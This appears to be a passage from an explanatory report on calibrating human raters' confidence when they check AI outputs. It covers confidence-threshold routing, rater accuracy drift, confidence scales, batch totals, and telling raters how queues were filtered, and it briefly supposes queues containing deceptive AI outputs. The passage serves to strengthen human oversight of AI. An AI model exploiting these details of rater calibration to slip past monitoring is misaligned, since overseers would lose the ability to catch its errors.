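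A queue can also change without anyone intending it. Yorke tested a rule that would send an output for human review if the model's score was below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the version. Part of this range may be an artefact, because in some versions the program may have read the score before the model reached its final answer. Still, an overseer who routes work by an AI's confidence should expect a new prompt or model to change which outputs reach the raters, and should collect new checked items after such a change.

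Raters' accuracy can also change over time. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the accuracy of unaided individual verdicts on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, after the same pool of raters had gained practice. If their confidence had stayed the same, a correction based on the first round would have underestimated their accuracy in the later one by more than seven points. Checking a few items every week is therefore better than checking 400 once.

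### Choosing the scale

With two possible verdicts, a scale from 50% to 100% is the simplest choice, as long as the form explains that 50% means a pure guess. Giving students in Konstanz the full range from 0% to 100% hardly changed their overconfidence, so the lower half adds little. The lower half can do harm if the form doesn't explain it, as in the study of AI-made videos.

Random errors at the ends of the shorter scale still distort the average, but correcting each level separately removes most of the distortion. None of the four explanations gives a reason to prefer another range.

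With more than two labels, the form has to specify what the confidence refers to. Jain and colleagues offered several labels but scored only whether raters had correctly separated "Accurate" sentences from the rest. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a sentence is "Unsupported" and a 40% chance that it is "Inaccurate". The rater should report 50% if the question is about the exact label, but 90% if it is whether the sentence is not "Accurate".

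Every extra level needs its own checked items, so four or five levels are enough for most programmes. The levels can be phrases instead of percentages. If checked items show that "mostly confident" verdicts are right 78% of the time, the overseer can read the phrase as 78%. Percentages are more useful before any checked items exist, because an overseer can compare them with a total estimate and explain to raters what each figure should mean.

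### Asking for the total

Gigerenzer and colleagues give "How many of the last 50 questions do you think you answered correctly?" as an example of a question about totals. Fifty is a sensible batch length for raters too. The Konstanz students' totals for two answers mostly repeated their confidence in the single answers, so a total for a very short batch gives the overseer little new information. A batch should also contain only one kind of work. If a rater gives one total for 25 medical answers and 25 pieces of code, the overseer can't tell which the rater found harder.

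The best time to ask is after the last verdict and before the rater sees any results, since the advance forecasts in Otomo and Kawachi's experiment didn't reliably predict performance. The question should also remind raters to count the guesses that probably turned out right, because leaving them out seems to be one reason totals come out low. The reminder shouldn't name a minimum, because raters may report that number.

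Asking raters for both kinds of judgment may change their answers. Griffin and Buehler's students gave more cautious frequency estimates when they had also judged single cases. An overseer who follows totals over time should keep the form the same, because the effect of new questions could be mistaken for a change in the raters.

The four explanations have different implications for whether to collect a rater's estimate of the total number of judgments they got right. Gigerenzer and colleagues would expect the total to be accurate when raters have seen their results on similar queues. Griffin and Tversky would expect it to be somewhat more cautious if the question makes raters think about how difficult the work is, though Griffin and Buehler found that this caution didn't go far enough. Researchers who study metacognition would expect the total to depend partly on how raters see themselves,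 and therefore on whether the overseer tends to point out their mistakes or their successes. The statistical account doesn't explain the gap between confidence and totals, but it gives a reason not to compare the accuracy of totals from easy and hard batches.

The ChatGPT users' inflated totals are a reason for caution. If the total and mean confidence differ greatly, at least one of them must be wrong. For an overseer with no checked items, that is a good reason to get some checked, but not a reason to believe the lower figure.

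### Telling raters how the items were chosen

Raters who receive a filtered queue usually can't tell how the filter works, but the overseer could tell them. If the rater in the earlier example knew that half of the queue was deceptive, they could work out that "90%" should be about 65%.

Real people probably wouldn't adjust that far. The students in Tversky and Griffin's coin experiments gave this kind of background information too little weight. If Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory is right, the news might affect totals more than item confidence, as the wine taster's knowledge of his friend's tricks did. Van Marcke and colleagues found that telling people how they ranked changed both kinds of confidence, so news about the queue might do the same. None of these experiments varied what people knew about how AI outputs were selected, so the size of the effect on raters is unknown.

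If the overseer does tell raters how difficult the queue is, a count is better than a general remark. Raters can use a count such as "Of the last 100 answers in this queue, 40 were wrong" to adjust their confidence, whereas "these are difficult" could lead them to lower every figure by an arbitrary amount, much like a general warning about overconfidence. The count has to come from a random sample of the current queue.

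The information may also change the verdicts themselves. Raters who learn that 40 in 100 answers are wrong may mark more answers "incorrect", and those who learn that only 2 in 100 are wrong may search less carefully. Either change would alter how often a "90%" verdict is right, so the overseer would have to refit the correction on items that raters judged after learning the error rate.
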